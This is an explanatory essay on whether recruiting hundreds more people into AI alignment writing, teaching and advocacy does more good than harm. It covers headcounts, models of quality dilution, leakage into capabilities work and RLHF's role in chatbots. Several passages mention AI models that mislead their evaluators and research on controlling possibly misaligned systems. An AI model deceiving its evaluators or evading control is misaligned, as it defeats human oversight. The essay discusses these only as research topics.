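# Whether large-scale outreach and exposition about AI alignment does more good than harm

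## The proposal to bring in hundreds of people, and how the dispute began

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and the name also covers research on that problem. It is difficult because developers train modern systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure, but a system that scores well may still have learned something other than what its developers wanted. The difference may only show in situations that the training never covered. Alignment is part of a wider field called AI safety, which also covers misuse, security, and the laws and institutions around the technology. Many people in that field think a failure of alignment in a capable enough system could be catastrophic for humanity.

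Since 2022 these people have argued about how many others should join them. One proposal is to bring in hundreds more to write about alignment, teach it and campaign on it. Critics expect a wider pool to lower the quality of the field's research and discussion so much that the effort would do more harm than good. Supporters answer that the field could produce more good work in total even if the average quality fell, and that many people who would be weak researchers could still explain alignment well. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

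### Four different jobs

A newcomer to this effort could be doing any of four jobs, and the case for or against the newcomer changes with the job.

Original research aims to produce new results, such as a method for reading what a neural network computes or a test that detects when a model misleads its evaluators. Ryan Kidd co-leads MATS, a programme that places junior researchers with experienced mentors. His 2023 memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research* distinguishes, within such research, between research leads, who have their own account of how AI could go wrong and what would help, and the contributors and engineers who work under them. Kidd thought that contributors were relatively easy to train and that leads were the bottleneck.

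Exposition explains existing ideas and results rather than seeking new ones. One kind, which the field calls distillation, makes a piece of research shorter, clearer and better motivated, usually for readers who already work on alignment or nearly do. The researcher John Wentworth asked for more of it in *Call For Distillers* (2022). Four months later, Hazell asked for the same across effective altruism in *Another call for EA distillers* (2022), with one person or a small team summarising the important ideas. Some such material already existed. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), a study of the field's literature, drew on 420 newsletter summaries, 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, and 582 wiki entries, as well as the research manuscripts.

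Teaching and recruiting newcomers is called field-building, or capacity-building by some funders. It covers courses, university groups, fellowships and career advice. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, also includes matching candidates with employers and advising donors. The result is a person in a job, who may be a researcher, a policy analyst or an operations manager.

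Outreach to the public and to officials tries to inform or persuade people, most of whom will never work on alignment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had funded 30 projects making AI safety content since it launched a digital media accelerator the year before, and that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The policy writer Anton Leicht wrote in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement was "quite likely to do more harm than good", but someone who agrees could still want many more researchers.

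People in the debate often switch between discussing one of these jobs and another, partly because the jobs overlap. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, classes podcasts and videos for large audiences as field-building, since such content is often someone's first introduction to the topic. A single video can both inform the public and recruit. MATS advertised its summer 2023 cohort partly through a mention on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, according to a comment under Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023).

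The field's attempts to categorize itself do not help much. A forum series on the subject opened with *Part 1*, which divided the AI safety community into strategy, governance, technical work and movement building. A reader replied that governance, alignment and field-building would be enough. Neither scheme gives exposition its own category. The confusion caused practical problems for at least one person, who was considering a career in movement building and asked for help in *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*. The writer hoped to have prominent critics read a definition of movement building before surveying them on which kinds they opposed and why.

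The force of the critics' objections depends on which job they have in mind. Writing a clear tutorial for working researchers doesn't send anyone into the job market or require months of supervision by a mentor. A bad tutorial can still waste readers' time, but that harm is smaller and easier to correct than a misdirected career.

### How large the field is

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs, counting two half-time workers as one) worked on AI safety, 300 on technical research and 100 on everything else. In September 2025, McAleese updated the total to about 1,100 FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work.

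For the new count, McAleese listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and estimated the staff of each. McAleese based the estimates on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and called the final figure for each "an intuitive guess". The larger technical entries include the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 full-time equivalent staff, Anthropic with 40 and Google DeepMind with 30. The non-technical list includes the European AI Office with 50 and the campaign group PauseAI with 20.

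McAleese's curves give growth of 21 percent a year for technical FTEs and roughly 30 percent for the rest. At 30 percent a year, 100 would grow to only about 220 in three years, so a good part of the apparent rise from 100 to 500 must come from counting more broadly. The two totals are better read as rough snapshots than as a measured rate of growth.

Several commenters thought the 2025 total was too low. One was surprised at how few people McAleese had listed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another said DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese acknowledged that the method could miss many staff who work on safety only some of the time.

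A third commenter noticed that the new dataset had raised the figures for all past years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers today was probably 50 to 100 percent higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200 instead of 600. But the method had also changed. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily, whereas the 2025 model gave each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, so it lists Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010. That change alone raises the figures for past years, and it is not evidence of how many people the count misses now.

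The number of BlueDot Impact alumni in the field is a better reason to suspect an undercount. BlueDot runs courses on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of its more than 7,000 students now hold full-time AI safety roles. If that is right, the alumni of one course provider would equal nine tenths of McAleese's total. Either McAleese's count leaves out many people or BlueDot defines an AI safety role more loosely, and probably both are true. *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference page, notes that McAleese tracked organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It attributes to 80,000 Hours a figure of "several thousand people" when researchers in academia and at the major labs are included. McAleese also overcounts in places, since a few of the listed policy institutes spend much of their time on AI ethics in general. All of these figures are for AI safety,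 and fewer people work on alignment in the narrow sense.

No newer headcount of this kind seems to have appeared. Extending McAleese's growth rates by one year gives nearly 1,400 FTEs for autumn 2026, but this is only a projection. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Kairos and Constellation, which run such programmes, reached a similar estimate of around 2,000 research fellows, plus some 300 in other kinds of work. Fellows cannot be compared directly with FTEs, because some programmes are part-time, most last only months, and anyone who completes two may be counted twice. Still, the yearly output of trainees is now about double the number of people McAleese could find in jobs.

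### What "hundreds" would mean

If "hundreds" means 300, that many full-time newcomers would have doubled the technical side of the field in 2022, or enlarged the whole field by three quarters. The same number is about 27 percent of the 2025 count, and the 2026 fellowships produce that many people in less than two months. The proposal would have been a drastic change when the dispute began, but, at least for recruiting, it is now smaller than what existing programmes already do.

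In 2022, 300 full-time explainers would have meant one for every technical researcher, which is surely more than anyone needed. If each wrote for only five hours a week, they would amount to fewer than 40 full-time equivalents, a much more modest proposal. For outreach, 300 communicators are not many, because the audience is a whole country's voters.

Some advocates of growth are now thinking of far more than hundreds of people. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post, Kidd considered what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growing tenfold in that time would require about 33 percent growth a year, only slightly faster than the rates McAleese found. Growing a hundredfold would require about 78 percent a year, and at that rate more than two fifths of the field would always have less than a year's experience.

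Part of the disagreement is whether the alignment field should be large at all. A commenter on McAleese's post gave two extremes: the Apollo programme, with around 400,000 full-time equivalents, and the law of universal gravitation, with one, Isaac Newton. The commenter thought projects like the Human Genome Project, with roughly 3,000 researchers, were a fairer comparison. The figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough. People who think alignment is closer to Newton's problem will see hundreds of extra people as irrelevant or even a hindrance, while those who compare it to the genome project will think the field still needs more staff.

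### The dispute from 2022 to 2026

The main events are these:

- **April 2022:** Wentworth posted *Call For Distillers*, asking for people to explain other researchers' work.
- **June 2022:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, which bears on the dispute because the harder alignment is, the less anyone can expect from adding weak or misdirected research.
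- **2022, month unknown:** A memo went round that argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety.
- **May 2023:** Kidd answered for MATS the charges that such programmes turn out more would-be researchers than there are jobs, feed capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) and fill the field with naive or overly deferential views.
- **November 2025:** Kidd's post on founders included the remark that the worry about dilution was hard to understand, and commenters explained it at length, some of them using MATS as their example.
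- **March 2026:** A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and a commenter replied that such work had probably been "strongly net negative to date" if one counts the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its results.

Wentworth had asked for explainers, and an explainer need not recruit anyone, but from the memo onwards the dispute was mostly about recruiting. The three criticisms that Kidd answered in 2023 all concern people who enter the field through a training programme. People have since used arguments from that dispute against writing and teaching as well, often without checking whether they still apply.

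The 2022 memo is known here only through Kidd's description in *AI safety undervalues founders*, which calls it influential and gives its argument in half a sentence, with no author, title or link. None of the commenters supplied them either. Kidd's 2023 reply may have been in part an answer to the memo, since its title has the same phrase, "mass movement building", in quotation marks, but it does not mention a memo. Kidd's own memo of May 2023 is a different document and argues for more people working in parallel. According to Kidd, the 2022 memo objected that mass recruitment "would dilute the quality of the field". It is unclear from this whether its author expected the average quality of work to fall or the total amount of good work to shrink.

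## What quality dilution is, and when it makes growth harmful

Quality dilution is a fall in the average quality of a field's people or output as more people join. To show that growth is net negative, or worse for the world than no growth, a critic has to point to damage beyond that fall. The argument is hard to follow partly because people use "quality" to mean at least four things, and growth can raise some while lowering others.

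### Four meanings of quality

A field's average contribution is the total value of its work divided by the number of people in it. If ten weak researchers join ten strong ones, the average drops, but the field still has the strong researchers' work, and the weak ones may add to the total.

An exchange about the MATS training programme, in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, shows how the two get mixed up. One commenter thought it obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. Another, speaking for the programme, replied that participants' technical ability had risen. This second commenter granted that the share of strong "Connectors", roughly people who link theory with experiments, seemed to have fallen, but thought their number had generally grown with the programme. A critic looking at the share of Connectors and a defender looking at their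 number could both be right.

Other people care mainly about the field's best work, because one method that made powerful AI systems safe would be worth more than any number of competent papers. Average quality is a poor guide to the quality of the best work. In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), Ma, Yao and colleagues found that papers from 2014 to 2024 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had a mean of 230 citations but a median of 35, because a minority of very highly cited papers raised the mean.

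"Quality" can also mean how easily a reader finds the good work among the rest. Suppose 100 strong researchers write one paper each, and then 300 weaker ones do the same. Every good paper still exists, but a reader who can't tell which ones are good without reading them now has to open about four to find one. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that the list of a field's fifty most-cited papers changes much less from year to year when the field publishes more. Strong new papers may be going unnoticed, or researchers may be writing fewer of them, and citation records don't show which.

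Growth doesn't have to lower average quality. Ma and colleagues studied 60,406 papers from seven AI conferences and divided each year's growth in citations by the growth in accepted papers. A result above 1 means that citations per paper rose. Every conference had a ten-year average above 1, from 1.46 to 2.34, although the ratio declined over time. These averages overstate the improvement, because if citations per paper double one year and halve the next, the two ratios average 1.25 even though citations per paper end where they started. ICLR grew fastest, at 55 percent a year, and had the most citations per paper, while IJCAI, a general AI conference, grew by 5 percent a year and had the fewest. Popular topics probably drove both the growth and the citations, so this comparison shows only that growth and quality can go together, not that growth improves quality.

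### When the total falls

Number the people in a field from 1 to n, strongest first, and let v(i) be the value of person i's own work in a year. Let C(n) be the crowding cost, the output that existing members lose because newcomers use their time, attention or shared forums. The field's total output is then

T(n) = v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n) − C(n)

and the average is T(n) divided by n. When one more person joins, the total changes by

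T(n+1) − T(n) = v(n+1) − [C(n+1) − C(n)]

which is the newcomer's own work minus the crowding cost that they add. Leaving crowding aside, the average falls whenever the newcomer is below it. The total falls only when the newcomer's v is less than the added crowding cost.

If the strongest people joined first, each newcomer would lower the average, but the field should still grow until the next person would take more from it than they add. By then the newest members would be far below average, so even a field of the right size would show dilution. Real recruits don't arrive strongest first, though. Kidd points out that most smart people work on something other than AI safety, so growth might even raise the average.

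Suppose 100 people produce an average of 10 units each, or 1,000 in total, and another 300 join who average 2 units each. In the table, the crowding cost is the share of the original group's 1,000 units that each newcomer uses up.

| Who joins | Crowding cost per newcomer | Output of original 100 | Output of newcomers | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 10 |
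| 300 averaging 2 | None | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 300 averaging 2 | 0.1% | 700 | 600 | 1,300 | 3.25 |
| 300 averaging 2 | 0.2% | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 300 averaging 2 | 0.3% | 100 | 600 | 700 | 1.75 |
| 270 at 2 and 30 at −10 | None | 1,000 | 240 | 1,240 | 3.1 |
| 270 at 2 and 30 at −10 | 0.1% | 700 | 240 | 940 | 2.35 |

Without crowding, the average drops from 10 to 4 while the total rises by 60 percent. A crowding loss of 0.2 percent per newcomer cancels that gain, and any larger loss makes growth net negative.

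If each newcomer reduces the original group's output by 0.2 percent, 300 newcomers reduce it by three fifths. At that rate, each newcomer takes about five minutes a week from each original member, which adds up to one member's full working day. A newcomer who is a fifth as productive as an original member would then break even, because a working day is a fifth of a member's week. A junior researcher under close supervision might well need that much time, but someone who writes introductory explanations that the original members never read would need far less.

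The example also assumes that every newcomer takes the same amount from the original group. If each one instead took 0.2 percent of what the group had left, the group would keep about 550 units and the field would still gain overall, with a total of about 1,150. A critic therefore needs to know both how much crowding one newcomer causes and how the effect accumulates as more arrive.

Some work may have a negative v, for instance a paper that leads a company to trust a faulty safety test. The last two rows of the table suppose that a tenth of the newcomers each do as much harm as an average original member does good. These harmful newcomers alone reduce the gain from 600 units to 240. With a crowding loss of 0.1 percent as well, the total drops to 940. Neither problem alone would make growth net negative at that size, but together they do. A single newcomer who did 598 units of damage would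 also cancel the work of the other 299.

A falling average is not good evidence that the newcomers are weaker. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models a community of N equally able researchers, each with a level of knowledge. Each researcher acts at random moments, once per unit of time on average, and either moves up one level by discovering something or copies a colleague who knows more.

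In one version, everyone can see who is ahead, so the leaders make discoveries and everyone else copies a leader. After someone moves ahead, each act of copying adds another leader, which makes it more likely that the next person to act will be a leader and push the frontier forward. With N researchers, each advance takes a number of actions proportional to √N. The community performs about N actions per unit of time, so the frontier advances by about √(2N/π) levels in that time, or roughly 8 levels for 100 researchers and 16 for 400. Quadrupling the number of researchers therefore doubles total progress but halves progress per person, because the newcomers have more to catch up on, even though they are as good as anyone else.

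In the other version, nobody knows who is ahead. Researchers choose at random between discovery and copying, and they copy from random colleagues. The formula that Nunn and colleagues derived then limits progress to about 1.44 levels per unit of time, however large the community gets. A lone researcher who only made discoveries would advance 1 level in the same time. Almost all the benefit of size in this model therefore depends on how easily people can find the best work. Neither version can show growth doing harm, because nobody in the model ever copies a mistake.

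### Strong-link and weak-link problems

Adding up contributions makes sense only if the outcome depends on their sum. Adam Mastroianni, who writes the newsletter Experimental History, distinguishes strong-link problems, where the best work decides the outcome, from weak-link problems, where the worst does. Music is a strong-link problem because listeners play what they like and hardly notice the rest. Food safety is a weak-link problem because very safe food from one shop doesn't help someone who ate poisoned food from another. Marginal Revolution's *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023) adds bank and computer security as weak-link problems, since an intruder needs only one way in.

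A pure strong-link outcome depends on the largest v(i), and a pure weak-link outcome depends on the smallest. Leaving crowding aside, adding a newcomer can't lower the largest v(i) or raise the smallest. So growth never hurts in a pure strong-link problem and never helps in a pure weak-link one, regardless of how the average changes.

Mastroianni thinks science is a strong-link problem. Wrong theories such as an earth-centred universe eventually died out, and better ones lasted. On this view, peer review and grant applications take a lot of effort to keep out bad work that would have mattered little, and they keep out some of the best work too. Marginal Revolution quotes Max Tabarrok's version of the argument, which is that if impact rises steeply with quality, even a perfect filter that removes the worse half of all projects achieves little. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility*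 (2017) argues similarly that scientists publish more than two million studies a year, so even a low proportion of excellent ones is a large number. This is less reassuring for alignment, which has far fewer papers, so a low proportion might mean two excellent results or none.

Alignment research fits the strong-link description when the aim is a new idea. One reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users would stay useful even if a hundred unreliable ones appeared beside it. The description fits less well when developers rely on the work directly. If a company runs ten safety tests before a release and its test for one danger is faulty, the other nine don't make up for it.

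A single textbook is closer to a weak-link problem, because a student who learns a wrong definition in chapter two may misread everything after it. Choosing among textbooks is a strong-link problem, because a teacher with ten to choose from needs only one good one. Online explanations of alignment are also a strong-link problem for readers who know which to choose, but many beginners have nobody to choose for them.

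In a public campaign, voters form a general impression of a movement from whoever reaches them, rather than searching for its best spokesperson. One reader of Experimental History proposed a category of "average level problems", such as everyday applied research, and campaigns seem to belong there too. If so, a fall in average quality is harmful in itself, though a larger campaign also reaches more people. Campaigns are also partly weak-link problems, because a single piece of bad work can do enormous damage once the public hears of it. Readers of Experimental History gave the example of Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism.

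Mastroianni counts nuclear proliferation as a weak-link problem because a single rogue state is dangerous however well France guards its weapons. The release of a dangerous AI system would be a similar problem if several developers could each build one capable of causing a catastrophe. The outcome would then depend on the least careful developer, and more safety researchers at the most careful one would help only if the other developers adopted what those researchers found.

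### The cost of discarding bad work

The argument that science is a strong-link problem assumes that people ignore bad work, which they can do only if they recognise it. One reader of Experimental History wrote that "Strong link dominance only exists if the weak stuff is ignored".

Readers may have a lot of unreliable research to recognise. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Only 151 findings, or 55 percent, were successfully repeated. A failed repetition doesn't prove that the original was wrong, but a reader of those journals can't safely assume that a finding is right.

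Researchers have also been slow to drop findings that failed to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at 80 papers from three earlier replication projects. The papers that failed had 153 more citations on average, and only 12 percent of the citations made after a failure acknowledged it. The size of the citation gap depends on adjusting for differences between the projects, and without adjustments, replicability correlates slightly with more citations. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* found no link between citations and replicability. None of these results suggests that researchers reliably prefer sound work.

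Some correction does happen. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that publishing the failure was associated with an average citation decline of 14 percent. But Mastroianni concedes that sorting good ideas from bad can take longer than a human lifetime, which is a serious problem for alignment researchers who expect dangerous systems within years.

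The best reply is that not every finding needs to be checked. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* describes a simulation in which scientists mostly repeat only the findings that attract interest, roughly the top tenth by citations. In psychology, nearly 40 percent of articles get five citations or fewer in their first three years, and a mistake in one of those will probably mislead few people. Checking only the prominent findings takes much less work, but the work still grows with the field. If the number of papers quadruples, so does the number in the top tenth. The supply of checkers may not keep up. Journal editors interviewed for *Overflow in science and its implications for trust* often described good reviewers as scarce.

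Checking also requires some idea of what good work looks like. In the simulations in *The natural selection of good science* (2020), good science survived when laboratories could spend resources on theory that helped them tell strong hypotheses from weak ones. Without such theory, it did not survive even when experiments were repeated. Alignment researchers disagree about which hypotheses are strong, so they may find bad work especially hard to discard.

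In the formula, the time people spend checking is part of the crowding cost, and bad work they keep trusting may have a negative v.

### What the harm argument needs

Where the total matters, a critic of growth needs three premises beyond a falling average:

1. Some contributions are negative. Weak or misdirected work has to do damage, since work that is merely useless leaves the total where it was.
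2. Newcomers impose crowding costs. They have to take enough time and attention from existing members to offset much of what they add.
3. Selection cannot remove either problem. If the field could cheaply turn away the people who would do harm or cost more than they add, it could grow and keep the gain.

Harmful work or crowding could make growth harmful on its own if it were large enough, but much less of each is needed when both are present. The argument also depends heavily on the field failing to keep out harmful newcomers. In the last row of the table, the field ends up at 940 units. Keeping out just six of the thirty harmful newcomers would bring it back above 1,000, and keeping out all thirty would bring it to 1,270. Screening would cancel the benefit of a perfect filter only if it took 1.1 units for each of the 300 newcomers, which is nearly six weeks of an original member's work.

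Kidd mostly answers the worry about dilution by denying the third premise, arguing that the field can set high standards for grants and advanced training, change how its forums display posts, and cut funding if all else fails. A commenter replied that such filtering stops working as the field grows, because the people it rejects have reason to learn how to get past it, and some will try to make the field's judgement worse to get in.

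## Whether weak or misdirected research does harm

If a newcomer's research is merely useless, the field loses only the time other people spend on it. To show that newcomers do more harm than that, a critic has to explain how someone sincerely trying to make AI safe could put the world in more danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and rationality, gave such an explanation in a June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*.

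### Mowshowitz's argument

The last seven of the 43 points in *AGI Ruin* concern the people trying to make AI safe. Yudkowsky thought that the field drew people to problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that it could not recognise real progress. A billion dollars would therefore buy mostly noise. Young optimists in other fields learn how hard a problem is when their ideas fail, but Yudkowsky expected the first serious failure in alignment to kill everyone, so nobody would learn from it. He also didn't know how to teach people to notice deadly difficulties without prompting. He thought reading his list would not make anyone a core researcher, because a core researcher could have written it.

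Noise is a crowding cost, since it makes good work harder to find. Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky was being too polite, and that much of the field's work was making the danger worse. His argument has four steps:

1. Few people grasp the hard problem, which is to keep a system far more capable than its makers safe the first time it could do irreversible damage.
2. Everyone else works on something that looks like alignment but avoids the hard part. Commenters called this "fake" alignment research.
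3. Such work makes AI more powerful, or it gives false comfort. In the worst case a developer believes it has solved alignment and switches on a system that it would otherwise have left off.
4. Recruiting brings in mostly people who will do this kind of work, so growing the field or raising awareness is "quite likely to be an actively bad idea".

Mowshowitz made two exceptions. Growth could still help if it brought in people who understood what they were facing, or people who would try to stop or slow AI development instead of trying to make it safe. The argument therefore does not rule out some public campaigns, and it applies most strongly to programmes that recruit researchers.

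Mowshowitz illustrated the point with two ways of spending $5 million. Paying 25 people $200,000 each could turn out worse than doing nothing. Paying it all to one promising genius would at least be better than nothing, because a funder writing such a large cheque would first make sure the recipient understood the problem. The genius would probably fail too, but without doing damage. Mowshowitz then objected to his own example, because someone that able might have unusually good ideas for making AI more powerful and might not know to keep quiet about them. He called this the real crux and said he didn't know which side was right. Yudkowsky had already doubted that paying famous scientists $5 million each would produce great alignment work, since funders couldn't tell good work from bad without his help. He was more hopeful about paying people after they had produced something good.

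Mowshowitz said that he did not work in AI safety and lacked technical knowledge, so his argument relies heavily on Yudkowsky's judgement of the field. He disagreed with Yudkowsky on one point, which weakens his own conclusion. He thought people could learn "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail, and believed he had picked up some of it from Yudkowsky's examples. A commenter remembered acquiring it during an internship, but suspected that the selection process had favoured people who would take to it. If teaching can produce more people who see the hard problem, a good explanation of the problem is one way to raise the share of useful recruits.

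### What recruits would otherwise have done

A commenter replied that field-builders mainly try to win over people who do capabilities research or plan to, and that moving such a person into useless safety work still slows AI down. Suppose a capabilities researcher speeds AI up by 10 units a year, and would speed it up by 3 units as a misdirected safety researcher. The move slows AI by 7 units a year even though it adds nothing to safety, provided that the old employer doesn't hire a replacement. But if the recruit would otherwise have been a physicist, the move speeds AI up by 3 units a year and still adds nothing to safety. The reply depends on where recruits come from, and the commenter gave no figures for that.

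The same commenter noticed a tension in Mowshowitz's argument. Deep insights into how AI systems form goals could well help developers build more powerful ones. But fake alignment research is supposed to be fake because it avoids deep questions, so it is odd to expect it to speed up AI more than research that aims to do so. Perhaps the best answer is that shallow work can be commercially valuable, as it has been in the history of chatbots.

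In another reply, a commenter said that most people who hear about the danger don't try to do alignment research. In the commenter's experience, they conclude that they would be no good at it. Some offer to do ordinary programming or even fetch the coffee, and many want to tell friends and family or help slow the industry down. The commenter allowed that bright young mathematicians might respond differently. This argument supports general outreach more than research fellowships, whose applicants have already decided to try research.

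Defenders of Mowshowitz argued that newcomers learn what counts as alignment research from the people they meet, and so from whoever is most numerous. They said a gifted student might do good work after meeting only researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, but not after meeting them among 10,000 people doing fake research. The first commenter countered that even if each recruit became less likely to do good work, a large enough rise in recruits would still increase the number who did. The reply was that wider recruiting also lowers the proportion of recruits with the potential for good work.

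Suppose a programme recruits 100 people and 20 of them do valuable work. If it grows to 400 people, 5 percent of them must do valuable work to match that number. At 4 percent, only 16 would.

A weaker mix of recruits cannot cause that loss by itself. If the original 100 still yield 20 valuable researchers and the extra 300 yield none, the rate falls to 5 percent but the total stays at 20. The total can drop to 16 only if expansion leads at least four people away from valuable work they would otherwise have done. So as long as misdirected work is merely useless, the case against expansion depends on some effect on the strong recruits, such as imitation or crowding.

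The result changes if misdirected work does damage. In the table below, each valuable researcher adds 1 unit, each of the others subtracts the amount in the first column, and the newcomers do not affect the original 100 recruits.

| Harm per misdirected researcher | Net output of the original 100 | Share of the extra 300 who must do valuable work to break even | Resulting share among all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
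| 0 | 20 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

If a misdirected researcher undoes a tenth of what a valuable one achieves, about one in eleven of the extra recruits must be valuable for the expansion to break even. If a misdirected researcher undoes a quarter, even the original programme has no net benefit, and a critic who believes this should want to close it rather than keep it small.

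A commenter on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) said that junior researchers took up AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they turn out to be misaligned, without fully understanding the leading group's reasons for working on it. According to the commenter, short grants and training programmes pushed these juniors into running experiments by their third day, when they should have spent six weeks reading first, and many of them more or less wasted their time. The commenter described this work as useless rather than harmful, but worried that copying the group's newer projects could do more damage, partly because the group had explained its reasons for them less fully. In this case the problem was too little exposition, and more of it might have made the newcomers more useful.

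### Leakage into capabilities work

Some recruits leave for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, and take what they have learned with them. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* used made-up numbers to show why this might not matter much. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the ratio would be 10 to 1. If a training programme then added 500 people to each group, there would be 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio would improve to 7 to 1.

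Whether the ratio is the right measure depends on what sets the deadline. Suppose dangerous systems arrive once capabilities researchers have put in 100,000 person-years. With 10,000 researchers that takes ten years, during which the 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 person-years of work. After the programme, the deadline arrives about six months earlier, but safety researchers do roughly 14,300 person-years of work before it. On these assumptions only the ratio matters, so a programme does good if it sends at least one person into safety for every ten it sends into capabilities, which is the existing ratio.

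The absolute pace matters for anything that extra people can't speed up, such as passing a law or watching how a deployed system behaves over several years. It also matters if Yudkowsky is right about recruits. If the 500 new safety researchers contribute nothing, the original 1,000 have only nine and a half years, so they do about 9,500 person-years of work instead of 10,000. The programme has then done harm, even though the headcount ratio has improved.

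Kidd estimated in 2023 that one additional median MATS scholar working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, which do little to bring about dangerous AI, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. At the lower figure, a programme could lose five of every six participants to capabilities research without doing net harm. A commenter speaking for MATS has since suggested that the figure is closer to 100, and reported eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities.

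These are guesses by people who run the programme, and they compare medians. The trainees who move into capabilities work are unlikely to be typical capabilities researchers. MATS gives participants access to mentors at leading AI companies and has acknowledged that this could attract people who mainly want a career in AI. A trainee who goes on to improve the most powerful models at one of those companies could do far more to speed up AI than someone working on image generation.

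Leakage can also include people whose job title is safety researcher. One commenter argued that some alignment research makes present systems reliable enough to sell without helping to control much more capable ones, and that anyone counting leakage should include it. In the 10-to-1 illustration, about 400 of the 500 new safety researchers could be doing the work of ordinary capabilities researchers before the ratio became worse than it was at the start. If each mislabelled researcher sped AI up as much as ten ordinary capabilities researchers, the limit would be 225. So in this illustration, a lot of the safety work could be mislabelled without worsening the ratio, unless that work is unusually effective at making AI more powerful.

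In 2018, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, began running workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), at first about nine times a year with some 15 participants each. One organiser's clearest recruiting success was a participant who went on to do capabilities work at OpenAI. We can't tell from one case how often this happened, but organisers can't judge the workshops simply by counting the participants who take the subject seriously and get impressive jobs, because that count would include this person.

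The largest possible leaks are whole companies, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In reply to the commenter who had blamed field-building for them, others argued that anyone who counts those companies as a harm must also count the benefits of the movement they came from, including its long public record of worrying about AI before the rest of the world did. One added that commercial investment in AI is now so large that new recruits are unlikely to speed up progress as much as the early ones did. That seems right for recruits in general, but less certain for someone with a rare technical idea.

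One participant in that exchange thought some field-building was predictably very good and some very bad. The commenter's rough test was whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining power, or to places that reward helping others understand the situation accurately. Exposition does well on this test if it is accurate and doesn't mainly advertise jobs at AI companies.

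### How alignment research helped to build chatbots

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the most detailed case that alignment research has sped up AI. Much of that case concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers like those they preferred. Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF for language models as a first step towards supervising systems that can do things their supervisors can't.

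RLHF also made language models much better products. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to answers from one more than 100 times larger that was trained without it. The comparison probably favored the smaller model, because it had been trained to please raters. In 2021 OpenAI was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, and some alignment researchers joined the project on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code, and ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

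Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped persuade the company to build large language models. His team presented its chatbot Sparrow as a way to improve alignment, and Sparrow later contributed to Google's Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to work on alignment directly. Ngo found this absurd because Anthropic was creating the system that it then proposed to align.

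Christiano has defended the work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He has also argued that holding back would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimate AI for a while and then make faster, more abrupt progress once they realise their mistake. Ngo replied that safety researchers have applied this reasoning to one source of progress after another. Each time they assumed that some other bottleneck would slow AI later, but if they speed up every source, no bottleneck is left.

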